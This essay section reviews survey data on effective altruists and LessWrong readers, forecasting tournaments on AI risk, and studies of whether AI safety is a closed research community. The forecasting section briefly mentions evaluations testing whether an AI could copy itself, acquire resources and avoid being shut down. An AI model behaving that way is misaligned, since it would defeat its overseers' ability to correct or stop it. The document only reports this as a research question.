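The most recent EA Survey, for 2024, had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than in 2022. Rethink Priorities, which runs the survey, can't say how well the respondents represent the movement, because nobody has a full list of effective altruists. It suspects that less engaged people often don't take part.

The newest LessWrong survey with published results is also from 2024. It had 279 respondents, half as many as the year before and less than a tenth of the 3,083 in 2016. Another survey ran from December 2025 to January 2026, but LessWrong's survey index, *Surveys*, listed no results from it as of June 2026.

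The median age was 31 in both surveys. Men made up 69% of the effective altruists and about 81% of the LessWrong readers, and at least three-quarters of each group were white. The two groups differed more in their politics. In the EA Survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre left and 7% called themselves libertarians. On LessWrong, the two most popular labels were "liberal" (36%) and "libertarian" (28%).

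Changes from one survey to the next are hard to interpret because different people answer. About three-quarters of the left-wing and centrist respondents whom Rethink Priorities could identify in 2022 did not reappear in 2024. Left-wing respondents were only slightly more likely than centrists to be missing, and 27% of the left-wing respondents who returned had moved to the centre left. Both findings weaken one reader's suspicion that left-wing members had quit over the movement's scandals.

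### What effective altruists want to fund

AI and global poverty are almost tied as effective altruists' top priorities, according to Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. About 1,850 people rated each cause by how many resources it should get.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
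| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

In 2015 global health and poverty was clearly ahead of other causes. AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since then, and they were the only causes whose ratings went up between 2022 and 2024.

The survey also asked people to divide the movement's resources among broad types of cause. On average they gave 37% to helping people in the near term, 24% to helping animals in the near term and 35% to longtermist causes. Peter Singer's figures of 61% for near-term causes and 35% for longtermist ones come from this question, so they are average shares of resources, not the percentages of members who prefer each type of cause.

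Highly engaged members gave 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to near-term human ones, while less engaged members gave 30% and 46%. These figures imply that a little over half of the respondents were highly engaged. If only a fifth of the movement is highly engaged, its averages would be about 32% for longtermist causes and 43% for near-term human ones. The survey may therefore make the movement look more longtermist than it is, although highly engaged members probably have more influence over what the movement does.

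Members disagree sharply about longtermism. The survey asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, a claim close to strong longtermism. The average answer was neutral because one large group agreed and another disagreed. Agreement had fallen very slightly since 2022. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, based on a separate 2024 survey, found members lukewarm about making longtermist causes the movement's main focus.

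People who agreed with the statement tended to give AI a higher priority. But about 70% of respondents rated AI highly while opinion on longtermism was split. Many of those who rated AI highly therefore probably worry about it for other reasons. A reader asked why anyone would call AI a longtermist cause when so many members expect trouble within ten years. Moss replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category. This doesn't settle the question, because the survey labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone who feared only for people alive today could reasonably have chosen it.

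The survey also gives some evidence of how members view the digital utopia that Gebru and Torres describe. Respondents were mildly sceptical that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. The two most common answers were strong disagreement and neutrality.

### What LessWrong readers expect

The median LessWrong respondent expected the Singularity in 2040, five years before Kurzweil's date. The middle half of the 201 answers ran from 2032 to 2060, so people who read the same website and the same arguments still differed by decades. A few chose dates so distant that the mean was 2677.

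They differ even more about danger. The median probability of a global catastrophe was 30%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 65%. The question covered catastrophes of every kind, so this isn't quite a p(doom). In a smaller survey in February 2026, people concerned with existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, which is closer to one. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, which they took to mean AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

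Few LessWrong readers act on the more exotic parts of the supposed bundle of beliefs. Only 5% had signed up or were finishing the paperwork for cryonics, which means having your body or brain frozen in the hope that future technology can revive you. 30% had decided against it.

The organiser also tested whether rationalists avoid the mistake in Yudkowsky's example of Bill the accountant, by asking about Donald Trump's tariffs and his government's spending cuts. One random group judged the two events separately and gave average probabilities of 36% for the tariffs and 23% for the cuts. The other group gave a 26% chance that both would happen, slightly more than the first group gave the cuts alone. The difference could be due to chance, but a group that reasoned well should usually have given the combination a clearly lower probability.

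Reading more of LessWrong didn't obviously help with forecasting either. The organiser scored 80 people from the 2023 survey by averaging the squared difference between their probabilities and the outcomes, so perfect forecasts would score 0 and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The average was 0.213 overall and 0.212 for people who had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's core essays. The test had only a handful of questions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, but rationalists have no reason from this result to assume that their forecasts deserve special trust.

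### How much the communities overlap

The LessWrong survey asked people which communities they belonged to. A larger survey of readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked similar questions and is a useful comparison because it had 5,975 respondents (*ACX Survey Results 2025*).

| People surveyed | Rationalist or LessWrong member | Effective altruist |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2024 | 46% yes, 42% partly | 26% yes, 31% partly |
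| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | 13% yes, 44% partly | 12% yes, 34% partly |

More than half of respondents to the LessWrong survey were at least partly effective altruists, a far larger share than in the general public. But 43% weren't effective altruists at all, so critics who assume that a LessWrong reader belongs to both movements will often be wrong. The survey doesn't show what share of effective altruists are rationalists, and its organiser looked for a matching question in the EA Survey but couldn't find one.

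Giving habits also suggest that LessWrong users and effective altruists differ somewhat. The median LessWrong respondent who answered the question had given $300 to charity in the past year, while 27% of effective altruists considered giving their main way of doing good.

### Putting worried and sceptical forecasters together

People who agree on much else still give very different estimates of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. Their project followed a 2022 tournament in which AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

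The Forecasting Research Institute ran the experiment in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven people worried about AI, mostly through effective altruist contacts, and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, argued online and on calls, and proposed questions whose answers would change their minds.

The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the other side's arguments. The institute found little sign that participants had failed to engage with or had misunderstood each other.

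The forecasting experiment was meant to identify events before 2030 that would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best candidates was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

To see why it would do so little, suppose the worried group thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI will show these abilities, and the sceptics think there is a 20% chance.

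| | Risk now | If AI shows the abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 24.6 | 12.5 |

The alarming result would more than triple the sceptics' estimate but still leave the groups further apart in percentage points. In relative terms they would be closer, with the worried group's estimate about 60 times the sceptics' instead of about 170 times. A single test rarely settles a disagreement this large, and an alarming result may mainly persuade people who were already worried.

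Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. They disagreed more about what would happen afterwards and which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that catastrophes on this scale are very rare and that people would have time to respond. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than ourselves is dangerous unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

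The two groups' forecasts were much closer over 1,000 years, so much of their dispute is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe in that period. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%, for a broader set of outcomes that included a large fall in population or very low wellbeing.

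A journal later published the study as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It records what 22 people thought in the spring of 2023, before AI agents were doing much useful work. Because the institute chose participants for their opposing views, their medians don't show what most experts or forecasters believed, even then.

### How the forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some of the predictions from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by mid-2025, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

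Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9% | 21% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | 7% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20% | 44% |
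| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2% | 9% |

The experts did better on all four, so a reader in 2022 should have trusted them more about AI's progress. It's less clear whether their higher estimates of extinction risk also deserved more trust, because the institute found no link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on existential risk. Someone who was wrong about how fast AI would pass tests could still be right that it won't kill everyone. But one of the sceptics' arguments in the 2023 experiment was that people would have time to respond, and faster progress weakens that argument.

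Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the 2025 forecasts of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that people may expect human-level AI later because they think tests are a poor guide to real ability, as Ege Erdil does, and not because they expect slower progress on the tests. We therefore can't use the accuracy of short-term forecasts of test results to decide whether Erdil or Eli Lifland is right.

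### Whether AI safety is a closed community

The critics also claim that a small network produces the research behind these beliefs. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined this in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which, like the TESCREAL paper, appeared in *First Monday* in 2024. They studied web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. A newcomer might find the field through a forum, get careers advice from 80,000 Hours and then win a prize for research on a problem the community had chosen.

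This account fits the history of LessWrong, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and it explains how a community can keep reinforcing its own assumptions. It describes how the parts of the community work together, but it doesn't measure how many AI safety researchers belong to the community or how often they rely on outsiders.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. Safety papers cover topics such as robustness, deceptive AI and existential risk, while ethics papers cover topics such as bias, fairness and accountability. They found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Random pairing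 among authors who worked purely on safety or purely on ethics would have produced a figure of about 51%.

A few people make most of the connections between the two fields. About 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the links, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from their analysis, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 90%.

The gap between AI safety and AI ethics is real, but the headline figure of 83% makes it look sharper than it is. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, a larger share than worked only on safety or only on ethics. The 83% is also higher than the separate figures for safety (74%) and ethics (68%), so it depends on how the study treated these mixed authors. Researchers usually write papers with people who study the same thing, so two branches of medicine might look just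 as separate.

A bigger limitation for the critics' purposes is that Roytburg and Miller didn't record whether any author belonged to a movement, though they trace AI safety's origins to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and say effective altruism has heavily influenced it. They also left out papers that hadn't appeared at conferences, which excluded much of the work that rationalists post online. Their results support the claim that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together, but not the claim that effective altruists or rationalists control safety research. The ethics researchers kept to themselves almost as much as the safety researchers did.

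How researchers define AI safety helps to keep the fields apart. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that many safety researchers would say their field aims to prevent harm from AI, yet treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They argue that the field should include this work and judge each project by how much harm it could prevent. This would answer part of Gebru's complaint, and researchers could still worry about superintelligence.

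A community can also be closed in the sense that outsiders rarely check its work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, so it can't show whether alignment researchers cite these checks less often than other AI researchers.
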